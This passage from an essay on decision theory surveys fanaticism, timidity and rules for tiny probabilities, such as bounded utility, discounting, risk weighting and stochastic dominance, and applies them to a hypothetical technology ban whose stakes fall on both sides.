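Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*, which other philosophers call fanaticism: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. This must be true however strictly one defines "slight".
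- *Non-transitivity*: A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof generalizes the devil's method:

1. Start with some payoff for certain, and pick a tiny probability, such as one in a million.
2. Suppose timidity is false. Then some cut in probability is slight enough that a larger payoff can always make up for it. Suppose a cut of 0.1 per cent is slight enough.
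3. Cut the probability by 0.1 per cent and raise the payoff until the new prospect is better than the old one. Repeat this 13,809 times, making the last cut a little smaller, and the probability is one in a million.
4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. So a one-in-a-million chance of some finite payoff is better than the original payoff for certain.

The same steps work for any starting payoff and any probability, which is what recklessness means. The proof doesn't multiply probabilities by values, so giving up expected value isn't enough to avoid its conclusion.

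Denying transitivity lets preferences run in a circle, as they can under bracketing. Someone with circular preferences could pay a small fee for each trade and end up with the ticket they started with. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity, though they think it is fair to take their paradox as some evidence against it.

Recklessness brings back Pascal's wager. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a guaranteed good outcome, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. They can use their resources to build a magnificent finite utopia or to look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research and keep going as success looks less likely, unless they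 become completely certain that it can't succeed.

Beckstead and Thomas give a second example that makes timidity harder to accept. A raffle has a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose the machine could be rebuilt to save 10,000, except that 1 per cent of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next rebuild saves 100,000 lives, or 998 in a malfunction, and so on. After 1,000 rebuilds, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. A timid person who rejects the final machine has to say which rebuild was a mistake, although each one saved only one fewer person in the 1 per cent of cases where the machine malfunctions, and ten times as many in the other 99 per cent.

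### Vast harms

The same proof works for harms. Suppose the first ticket carries one year of suffering for certain, and each trade multiplies the suffering by ten and makes it 0.1 per cent less likely. Each trade seems to make things worse. By transitivity, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering for 10^50,000 years is then worse than one year of suffering for certain. Someone who accepts this for every loss and every probability is *negatively reckless*, and will take a guaranteed harm to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Someone who avoids that conclusion must be *negatively timid*, and will sometimes accept any amount of extra suffering for a slightly lower chance of it.

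Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity especially hard to believe. Perhaps a person's billionth happy year adds less value than the first, but further years of misery don't seem to get less bad.

Russell calls the two theses positive and negative fanaticism, and notes that it is natural but not inevitable to hold both. The difference matters when one policy carries a small chance of vast good and a small chance of vast harm. Suppose each chance is one in a million, and the policy's ordinary effects are worth 1 unit, for better or worse. A fanatic counts a vast outcome in full, at 10 billion units. For simplicity, suppose that anyone else caps it at 1,000. After multiplying by the probability, the results are:

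| Fanatical about | Vast good | Vast harm | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 10,000 | −10,000 | Compare the two closely |
| Gains only | 10,000 | −0.001 | Adopt the policy, even if its ordinary effects are bad |
| Losses only | 0.001 | −10,000 | Reject the policy, even if its ordinary effects are good |
| Neither | 0.001 | −0.001 | Go by the ordinary effects |

People who are fanatical about both gains and losses, like the government considering a ban, must compare the two probabilities.

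Someone who is fanatical only about losses would reject the policy even if the harm were a thousand times less likely than the good. This resembles a one-sided analysis, but the calculation includes both outcomes, and the cap makes the good one negligible. A critic therefore has to argue against the cap, because pointing out the good outcome wouldn't change the conclusion. The cap doesn't settle the choice if rejecting the policy could also cause a vast harm, because both harms count in full.

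### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas's most striking argument against timidity, and so for recklessness, concerns people whom nobody here can affect. Suppose a timid theory ranks a 50.1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 50 per cent chance of saving any larger number. It must then rank the cautious plan below at least as high as the bold one:

| | 50% chance | 0.1% chance | 49.9% chance |
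|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 1,000 saved | 1,000 saved | 0 saved |
| Bold plan | 1,000 + 1 billion saved | 0 saved | 0 saved |

Both plans save at least 1,000 people in the first column. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, Francis suggests that these might be people in another galaxy whom somebody else is trying to rescue, with a 50 per cent chance of success. We have no influence over that attempt. Our cautious plan adds only a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, while our bold plan adds a 50 per cent chance of saving a billion.

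The bold plan is obviously better, but the totals are still the ones in the table, so the timid theory can't rank it higher. If the distant rescuer had decided not to try, the theory could rank it higher. What we should do here would therefore depend on a stranger's decision in another galaxy. A timid theory's threshold needn't fall at such ordinary numbers, but it has to fall somewhere, and the same example will work there.

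### The Indology argument

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for the conclusion that most people find absurd. In its example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing blissful lives to continue indefinitely in the far future, on computers made from positronium, an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

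Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people offered insurance against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss would pay nothing for it. These findings show that people wrongly treat 1 per cent as zero, but they are much weaker evidence that people are wrong to treat one in 10¹⁰⁰ as zero.

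The Indology argument doesn't rely on such findings. It takes its name from the study of India's past:

1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then in some case a tiny chance of saving any number of lives is no better than saving one life for certain.
2. Events in the ancient Indus Valley shouldn't affect this ranking, since nobody can change them. If archaeologists knew exactly how much good and bad those lives contained, adding that amount to both options would leave the ranking as it was.
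3. In fact nobody knows the amount. If the uncertainty is wide enough, and has heavy tails in both directions, the risky option has the better chance of bringing the world's total value up to any given level. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that Russell used to compare lotteries.
4. So people should now judge the risky option better, while knowing that whatever the archaeologists discover, they will then judge it no better.

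The third step is the surprising one. Suppose the risky option has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Saving one life for certain helps the world reach a given total only if the world would otherwise have fallen exactly one life short. If the chance of that is one in a billion, the safe option adds one in a billion to the chance of reaching the total. The risky option, if it succeeds, makes up almost any shortfall. If there is an even chance of a shortfall it could make up, it adds one in two million, which is 500 times as much. The heavy tails ensure that the risky option also adds more for extremely high and extremely low totals.

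Wilkinson thinks accepting the fourth step would be more absurd than accepting fanaticism. If people already know what they would conclude after years of research, they should draw that conclusion now.

### Russell's reply

Russell argues that both arguments rest on general principles that fanatics can't accept either. The galaxies argument appeals to *separability*, the idea that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests it with lottery W, the St Petersburg game for happy lives, and its two extra-coin variants, X and Y:

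| | Extra coin heads, game ends on toss 1 | Heads, toss 2 | Heads, toss 3 | Extra coin tails, game ends on toss 1 | Tails, toss 2 | Tails, toss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Stochastic dominance implies that W is better than both X and Y. Suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. Separability implies that replacing X here with W is an improvement, and so is replacing Y there with W. W in both places must therefore be better than X here and Y there. But the last two rows are identical, so separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true if all that matters is the number of happy lives. Someone could accept both principles by holding that each galaxy has its own limit on how much value it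 can contain, but that would also remove the case for fanaticism.

The Indology argument depends on a different principle, which Russell calls *negative reflection*. Under this principle, if one option would not be better than another once we learned the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, then it is not better before we learn the answer.

Fanatics violate this principle too, so Wilkinson's complaint about people who reject fanaticism also applies to them. If a lottery's prizes grow fast enough, a fanatic will prefer the lottery to any prize it could pay. Suppose there are two such lotteries, drawn separately, and the second has slightly larger prizes. The fanatic prefers the second, but knows that whatever finite prize it pays, they will wish they had the first lottery, which is still undrawn. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson maintains that the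 premises of a closely related argument can survive Russell's objections.

Russell's reply weakens the Indology argument more than the galaxies argument. Beckstead and Thomas need separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, and Russell confirms that this restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. He asks why anyone should believe it once the general principle has failed. One answer is that rules that hold in finite cases often fail in infinite ones. The value of the Pasadena game depends on the order in which one adds its terms, but that is no reason to doubt that a finite sum is the same in any order. This answer doesn't help the Indology argument, which involves uncertainty about the past with infinitely many possible outcomes.

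Russell also finds that a weaker set of principles, including a finite version of reflection, leads to fanaticism about gains or about losses, but not necessarily both. For example, someone could be fanatical only about losses if they gave a world with n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, with negative numbers standing for unhappy lives. Totals of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 would then have utilities of −¼, −½, −1, −2 and −4. Adding a known number of distant lives to every option multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, so it never changes the ranking. Starting from zero, adding happy lives can never raise utility by more than 1, but falling to −40 lowers it by about 1.1 trillion. This person would therefore turn down any number of happy lives to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 unhappy ones.

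Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views, but being unsure can still lead to recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who gives reckless theories a small chance of being correct and treats this uncertainty like any other, by maximizing expected utility. Under mild conditions, this person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so the person must be reckless. They could avoid this by following only the theory they think most likely, as Gustafsson and Torpman propose, but they would then ignore every other theory, even one they think almost as likely.

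### Doing without a formal theory

Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a fourth option. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a model of rational choice, not the standard for it. People made sensible decisions for hundreds of thousands of years without it. Physicists don't apply quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem, though both theories look general. And many decision theorists already accept that their methods fail for the St Petersburg game. So Schwitzgebel thinks people may disregard decision theory's recommendations when probabilities are tiny enough. He doesn't specify how tiny because he doesn't believe there is a precise boundary.

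Richard Chappell objected in the comments that anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be reckless, timid or intransitive, even without a formal theory. Schwitzgebel answered that he needn't commit in advance. He thinks it reasonable to accept the offer of 10 years and refuse the one of 10^500. He added that if the devil appeared, the experience would upset his beliefs about the world so much that he can't say what he would do.

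Chappell is right about the logic, but Schwitzgebel's answer is sensible for devils and muggers, because almost nobody will ever have to choose a whole sequence of responses to them. It is less satisfactory for a government, which has to decide about many remote dangers and explain why it acted on some and ignored others. Its officials would have to rely on their judgement of each case. They would still have one useful constraint, which is that if the chance that a ban prevents a catastrophe is too small to take seriously, an equally small chance that the ban causes one is too.

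It is also unclear which probability has to be tiny. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that people working to prevent human extinction are trying to make a small change in a risk that may be quite large, rather than taking a slim chance to avert otherwise certain extinction. If a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, neither catastrophe nor survival is improbable, and only the difference is tiny, at one in a million.

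Tarsney shows that always preferring a sure improvement to such small differences leads in a circle. A three-state version uses large shifts in probability so that the whole pattern fits in a table. Each state is equally likely, and higher numbers are better:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

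Each trade adds 1 in every state but takes 4 away in one of them. Someone who thinks the gain of 1 outweighs a one-in-three chance of losing 4 will accept all three trades and end up with 3 for certain instead of 4. With a million states, each loss has only a one-in-a-million chance, but a million trades still leave the person worse off for certain.

Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow some pairs of prospects to have no ranking. They may then accept or refuse any single trade, as long as they treat their past choices as binding. Someone who has accepted the first two trades is committed to ranking the third row at least as high as the first. Since the first row is plainly better than the last, the third must be better than the last too, so they must refuse the third trade.

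Unlike Schwitzgebel's proposal, this gives people a definite reason to stop before they lose for certain. But it leaves the earlier choices open. Two governments could agree on every probability and value, and one could adopt the ban while the other rejected it, without either making a mistake. Maximality also permitted both choices, but only because the experts couldn't agree on the probabilities.

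## Decision rules for tiny probabilities, applied to stakes on both sides

A government deciding on a single ban may want a rule that recommends one option rather than permitting both. Philosophers have proposed several rules that are meant to do this without letting tiny probabilities dominate the decision. These rules leave the probabilities unchanged but adjust how much weight they get, whereas Yudkowsky's leverage penalty lowers the probability of the mugger's story.

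The ban on a new technology is a hard test because the stakes are enormous on both sides. It causes 1,000 certain deaths, and has a 1-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.95-in-a-million chance of causing one. If 10 billion lives are at stake, the ban loses 500 lives in expectation, but if 10¹⁶ are at stake, it saves about 500 million. In the second case, the ban comes out ahead only because the two probabilities differ by 0.05 in a million, a difference nobody could measure.

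### Putting a limit on losses

*Bounded utility* sets a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. In the simplest version, the utility of x deaths is

u(x) = −min(x, L),

where L is the limit. If L is a billion, each death up to the billionth counts as 1 and any further deaths count as nothing. A smoother formula, −L × (1 − e^(−x/L)), makes each death count slightly less than the one before, and gives almost the same results here.

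With a limit of a billion lives, the difference of 0.05 in a million is worth

(0.05 / 1,000,000) × 10⁹ = 50 lives,

instead of 500 million. It no longer outweighs the 1,000 certain deaths, so the government rejects the ban whether 10 billion or 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. In the condition for adopting the ban, p − q > c / N, the limit L replaces N whenever it is smaller. Here c / L is 1 in a million, so even if the ban had no chance of causing a catastrophe (q = 0), it would only break even.

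Bounded utility is attractive mainly because it lets people keep the rest of expected-value reasoning. Every prospect has a finite value, including the St Petersburg game and the gambles in de Blanc's theorem. Beckstead and Thomas also think a limit on utility most naturally explains why someone might refuse the devil's later trades. If a person's life is already about as good as more years can make it, multiplying the years by ten adds almost nothing.

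That explanation is much less convincing for deaths, since the billion-and-first victim of a catastrophe loses as much as the first. More than 8 billion people are alive today, so a limit of a billion implies that killing everyone is no worse than killing one person in eight.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, proves that if the value of a world is the sum of how well things go for each individual, bounded theories sometimes recommend a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, suppose a billion people, chosen at random from 8 billion, will die unless the government takes a gamble that has a 99 per cent chance of killing everybody. If the theory counts no loss as worse than a billion deaths, doing nothing has a loss of 1 billion and the gamble has an expected loss of 0.99 billion. The theory therefore recommends the gamble, although it raises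 each person's chance of dying from 12.5 per cent to 99 per cent.

If all deaths are equally bad and the limit only represents an attitude to risk, that attitude is an extreme taste for risk when losses are large. Most people want the opposite from a government facing a catastrophe.

Raising the limit would make these results less extreme, but it would also change the verdict on the ban. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the government rejects the ban only if L is below 1,000 ÷ 0.00000005, or 20 billion lives, which is about two and a half times the number of people now alive. At a limit of a trillion, the difference of 0.05 in a million is worth 50,000 lives, and the government adopts the ban. So anyone who uses a limit to reject the ban has to hold that losing everyone now alive and all future generations is at most about two and a half times as bad as losing only those now alive.

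Bounded theories can also recommend long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was splendid too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everybody if the official history is true, while another would benefit a few people, and only if there was a conspiracy. If the past was splendid, the world is already so close to the upper limit on value that the first policy adds almost nothing, so a bounded theory may favour the second.

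A lower limit works the same way. If a war has almost certainly killed 3 billion people, and the limit is reached at a billion deaths, saving another million people adds no value. The theory would rank that below a plan to save ten people that works only if the reports of the war are false.

### Ignoring small probabilities

*Small-probability discounting* treats any probability below a threshold t as zero. An option's value is then the sum of probability times utility over the outcomes whose probability is at least t. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in a letter of 1714. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it more recently, and Monton named it "Nicolausian discounting".

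Ignoring probabilities below a threshold matches how people usually explain their refusal to pay the mugger, but the threshold is hard to justify. If it is one in a million, a chance of 1.01 in a million counts in full and a chance of 0.99 in a million is ignored, though the two are almost equal. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people rarely have evidence fine-grained enough to support a definite figure for a very improbable outcome, and that when they lack such evidence, they sometimes have good reason to round the probability down to zero.

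This is more persuasive than a bare threshold, but it supports a different conclusion about the ban. If experts can't tell a chance of 1 in a million from one of 0.95 in a million, they have a reason to ignore the *difference*. That leaves the 1,000 certain deaths as the only known effect, and the government should reject the ban. Poor evidence doesn't show that either chance is zero, and small risks that a government ignores one at a time can add up, as they did for the regulator with ten chemicals.

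A second difficulty is that the rule's advice depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as the mugger's threatened blow illustrated. A danger with a 1-in-100 chance of striking this century has only about a 1-in-5-billion chance of striking in any given minute. With a threshold of one in a million, a government would prepare for the danger if it considered the century as a whole but ignore it if it considered each minute separately. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no theory of this kind can avoid this dependence.

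A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests adding neighbouring outcomes together until each group's probability passes the threshold. This works for the minutes, since about four days of them have a combined chance of one in a million. It works less well for the mugger, because the outcomes closest to his 10¹⁸ happy days, such as 10¹⁷ days, are also extremely improbable. The group therefore has to grow until it includes the ordinary case in which he brings nothing, and averaging over that group restores the full expected value of his offer.

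*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any way of deciding which small probabilities to ignore either produces fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the standard theory or leads to circular preferences.

With stakes on both sides, a rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold can create a one-sided analysis even when every harm is listed. Suppose 10 billion lives are at stake and the threshold is 0.97 in a million. The chance that the ban prevents a catastrophe is just above the threshold, so the expected 10,000 lives saved count in full. The chance that the ban causes one is just below, so the expected 9,500 deaths count as zero. After subtracting the 1,000 lives the ban is expected to lose in other ways, it appears to save 9,000 lives, although it actually loses 500 in expectation.

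Dividing up the possibilities can also shift the result in the other direction. Suppose the threshold is lowered to 0.9 in a million, and the ban could prevent a catastrophe in two ways, each with a 0.5-in-a-million chance. Someone who lists them separately ignores both but still counts the harm, so the ban appears to lose 10,500 lives. A supporter and an opponent of the ban could therefore apply the same threshold to the same facts and each find a large margin in their own favour.

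### Ignoring both tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, *tail discounting*, though they don't endorse it. It ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and cuts off both ends, instead of looking at each outcome's own probability. An outcome is in the left tail if the chance of something at least as bad is below a threshold ε, and in the right tail if the chance of something at least as good is below ε. The rule compares options by their expected value outside the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. If an outcome straddles the edge of a tail, only the part of its probability outside the tail counts.

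This prevents the false gain. With ε at 0.97 in a million, a catastrophe without the ban has a 1-in-a-million chance, of which 0.03 in a million lies outside the tail. That amounts to 300 expected deaths. With the ban, the whole 0.95 in a million lies inside the tail, leaving the 1,000 certain deaths. The ban therefore loses 700 lives instead of saving 9,000. The table shows the results for other thresholds when 10 billion lives are at stake:

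| Threshold (in a million) | Net lives saved, ignoring small probabilities | Net lives saved, ignoring both tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −500 | −500 |
| 0.97 | 9,000 | −700 |
| 1.10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Cutting the same amount from the tail of each option can shrink the difference between them but not enlarge it. Dividing the catastrophe more finely also makes no difference, because the rule uses the total chance of everything at least as bad.

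The threshold is still arbitrary, and tail discounting treats options close to it strangely. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, with a probability a trillionth of a percentage point below the threshold, would be no better than a slightly higher chance of creating one life. Just above the threshold, tail discounting is as reckless as maximizing expected value. If the threshold ε is 1 in 100,000 and value has no limit, then for any good outcome that is certain, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of some larger finite payoff is better.

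The figures in the table also depend on the ban's catastrophe being the worst thing that could happen. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of something even worse, with or without the ban. The ban's catastrophe is then no longer in the left tail of either option, and the difference of 0.05 in a million counts in full. Kosonen uses this to defend work on preventing human extinction. As Francis explains, Kosonen argues that worlds worse than extinction and worlds better than it are both likely enough for extinction to lie outside both tails.

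If that is right, the ban should be rejected when 10 billion lives are at stake and adopted when 10¹⁶ are, under both tail discounting and expected value. Tail discounting would then not stop tiny differences from deciding such questions, though under it Pascal should still keep his wallet if the mugger's reward lay in the right tail.

### Ignoring abnormal possibilities

*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, keeps a threshold but applies it to abnormality instead of probability. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that, given a person's evidence, it would need more explanation than its opposite. Under the theory, which Smith first set out in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, a person may leave out every state of the world whose abnormality is above the threshold and calculate expected utility from the rest.

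An outcome can be improbable without needing special explanation. Building materials sometimes release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in tiny amounts. If a builder knows only the average, a high level in a particular batch is improbable but wouldn't need special explanation, so the builder can't ignore the risk. If someone had tested the batch thoroughly and found no radiation, a high level would need explaining, and the builder might be entitled to ignore the risk. Smith also has Balfour's errand in mind. A drive to the shops that started a nuclear war would need a great deal of explanation, so a shopper may ignore that risk and choose the shop with the lower prices.

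Abnormality also handles subdivision better than probability does. Under the axioms Smith adopts, a possibility is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal way it could come about. So if a danger over a century isn't abnormal enough to ignore, dividing the century into minutes can't make the danger in every minute abnormal enough to ignore. The disadvantage is that if each of a million dangers is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the possibility that at least one of them occurs, however probable that is.

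Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that ignoring any state can lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse. If two bans have the same effects in all the normal states, but one also causes a catastrophe in an abnormal state, a person who ignores that state is indifferent between them. Smith proposes breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which selects the safer ban. But Beckstead and Thomas note, about discounting in general, that a tie-breaker doesn't help when the options are only almost tied. If the dangerous ban saved one more life in the normal states, someone ignoring the abnormal state would choose it.

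In Smith's theory a person may follow either ordinary expected utility or the restricted version. Suppose both of the ban's possible catastrophes are abnormal enough to ignore. With 10 billion lives at stake, the ban loses 500 lives on the ordinary calculation and 1,000 on the restricted one, so the government must reject it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the ban is better than no ban on the ordinary calculation but worse on the restricted one, so the government may adopt or reject it.

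The answer changes if only one of the catastrophes is abnormal. Supporters of the ban might say that a disaster caused by the technology would need little explanation, because scientists understand the mechanism, while a disaster caused by the ban would need a long one. The restricted calculation then leaves out the ban's harm but keeps its benefit, and again gives a false gain of 9,000 lives. The experts presumably took the long explanation into account when they put the chance of the harm at 0.95 in a million, so leaving the harm out would count the same weakness against it twice.

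### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended *risk-weighted expected utility*, which separates how much people value an outcome from how they feel about risk. For a prospect with two possible outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(P) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where P is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If r(P) = P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) = P², the improvement over the worse outcome counts for less, so the person is averse to risk. The result with P² is the same as if the person had to play the gamble twice and keep the worse of the two results.

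Suppose someone can save 10 lives for certain or take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Many people would choose the certain 10. Ordinary expected utility can explain this only by giving the eleventh life less utility than the tenth. With r(P) = P², all lives count equally, but the gamble is worth 9 + (0.25 × 2) = 9.5, which is less than 10. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks lives are equally valuable and caution is still reasonable.

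It may seem that extra weight on the worst outcomes should settle the ban, but each option contains the same worst outcome. Without the ban, playing twice and keeping the worse result doubles the chance of a catastrophe from 1 to about 2 in a million. With the ban, it doubles from 0.95 to about 1.9 in a million. With 10 billion lives at stake, the results are:

| Risk function | Weighted deaths without the ban | Weighted deaths with the ban | Net lives saved by the ban |
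|---|---|---|---|
| r(P) = P | 10,000 | 10,500 | −500 |
| r(P) = P² | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| r(P) = P³ | 30,000 | 29,500 | 500 |

Risk aversion multiplies the difference between the two chances of catastrophe, but not the 1,000 certain deaths. If the multiple is k, the ban is worth having when k × (p − q) > c / N, where p is the chance that the ban prevents a catastrophe, q is the chance that it causes one, c is the number of certain deaths, and N is the number of lives at stake. This helps whichever option has the smaller chance of catastrophe. If the ban had a 0.95-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing one, P³ would turn an expected loss of 1,500 lives into a weighted loss of 2,500.

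To calculate this correctly, a government has to list the final outcomes of each option. If it lists only the changes the ban makes, preventing a catastrophe looks like an improbable gain, and P² reduces its weight from one in a million to one in a trillion. Causing a catastrophe looks like an improbable loss, and P² nearly doubles its weight. The ban then seems to lose 20,000 lives, although the correct calculation shows that it breaks even. So risk aversion can also produce a one-sided analysis if people measure gains and losses from the status quo.

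Buchak's theory doesn't stop small probabilities from deciding when the stakes are large enough. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, P² values the ban at about a billion lives instead of 500 million. It doesn't defeat the mugger either. Pascal gave him a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, which P² reduces to one in 10³². The mugger can respond by promising 10³⁴ happy days, which are worth 100 days to Pascal after the adjustment. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that the theory is reckless unless utility has an upper limit, just as expected utility is. (They also show that tail discounting is an extreme form of it, with a risk function that ignores both ends of the scale.)

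Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that even cautious people have reason not to weight risk case by case. Zhao says they should think of each choice as part of a larger series, and over the whole series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to maximize expected value.

A coin bet pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Under P², which squares the chance of winning, one bet is worth −100 + (0.25 × 250) = −$37.50, so a cautious person refuses it. But 100 such bets have an expected profit of $2,500 and only about a 2 per cent chance of ending in a loss, so the same person should accept all 100 together.

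This is a good argument about medical treatments or road safety, where governments make many decisions and good and bad luck largely even out. It is weaker for the ban, because a catastrophe that killed 10 billion people would outweigh the results of all the other decisions.

### Stochastic dominance

The last rule is based on stochastic dominance, the almost undisputed principle that Russell used to rank lotteries. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, in which a person may choose any option that no other option dominates.

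The theory seems to permit far too much. It would allow someone to choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save at least one person. Tarsney answers that people who care about how much good there is in the world don't know how much there is already, and that this *background uncertainty* makes the dominance rule exclude many more choices.

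His basic example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. We can then add a background total that the choice can't affect. For example, the most likely total might be 0, with a 5.3 per cent chance, and each step away from 0 in either direction might be 10 per cent less likely than the step before. The gamble raises the overall total to at least a given level if it succeeds and the background was one or two lives short of that level. It drops the overall total below that level if it fails and the background was exactly there.

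| Level to reach | Chance that the gamble lifts the world to it | Chance that the gamble drops the world below it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The first chance is larger at every level, including those not in the table, so the gamble now dominates doing nothing. The gamble would not dominate if each step were half as likely as the one before, because at a level of −10, the two totals just below would together have only three-quarters of the probability of −10 itself. The background therefore has to be wide, and its probabilities can't fall too fast.

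Tarsney argues that nobody's evidence could justify a background distribution whose tails fall much faster. The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, the whole universe is many times larger, and cosmologists know no upper limit on its size. If someone gives even a small probability to a theory with heavy tails, their overall distribution also has heavy tails, because that theory contributes most of the probability at extreme enough values.

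Wilkinson's Indology argument relies on the same mechanism, but Tarsney uses it to derive a limit. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and a long shot has probability p of saving a vast number. With the background in the table, saving one life lifts the world to a level of 1 if the total was exactly 0, which has a 5.3 per cent chance. The long shot does so only if the total was 0 or lower, which has a 53 per cent chance, and the long shot succeeds. To match the certain option, p must therefore be at least 10 per cent. A larger prize doesn't lower this minimum, because any prize big enough to raise the total to 1 already counts in full.

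A wider background distribution lowers this threshold because it spreads probability more thinly. The threshold is roughly the number of lives the certain option saves, divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If that width is a billion lives, a long shot must have about a one-in-a-billion chance before anyone is required to prefer it to saving one life for certain. People are still allowed to choose a long shot with a lower chance if its expected value is higher.

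Tarsney also calculates how much harder it is to require a long shot than an ordinary gamble. Suppose each gamble has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, and the background has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre:

| Lives the gamble might save | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

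For the ordinary gamble, the two rules nearly coincide. For the more improbable one, dominance requires a chance about twelve times as high.

The same reasoning applies to the ban, with the 1,000 certain deaths as the sure thing and the probability difference of 0.05 in a million as the long shot. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the ban dominates only if that difference is larger than about 1,000 divided by the width of the background, so the width must be roughly 20 billion lives or more. If the width is a trillion, the government must adopt the ban. If it is only a billion, neither option dominates and the government may choose either. With only 10 billion lives at stake and a trillion-life width, rejecting the ban dominates adopting it. An official who takes Tarsney's cosmology seriously should therefore follow expected value in both cases, though not when the probability difference is around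 one in 10³⁰.

This rule's threshold is the least arbitrary of those considered here, because it comes from a person's own uncertainty rather than a number somebody picked. But as Tarsney recognizes, this has an odd consequence. Two governments could agree about everything the ban might do, yet one could be required to adopt it while the other was free to refuse, only because they disagreed about how much life there might be in distant galaxies. A timid theory has a similar fault. The calculation also assumes that the background is independent of the choice, so an official has to leave out of the background anything the ban might affect.

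Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, objects that it is absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. Sempere would keep expected value as the main rule and use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. Dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game because the Altadena game always pays a dollar more. If the ban's possible catastrophes had no finite expected value, dominance would still favour a version of the ban certain to kill 900 people over an otherwise identical one certain to kill 1,000. But it might not determine whether either version was better than no ban.

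## The dispute over pausing AI development

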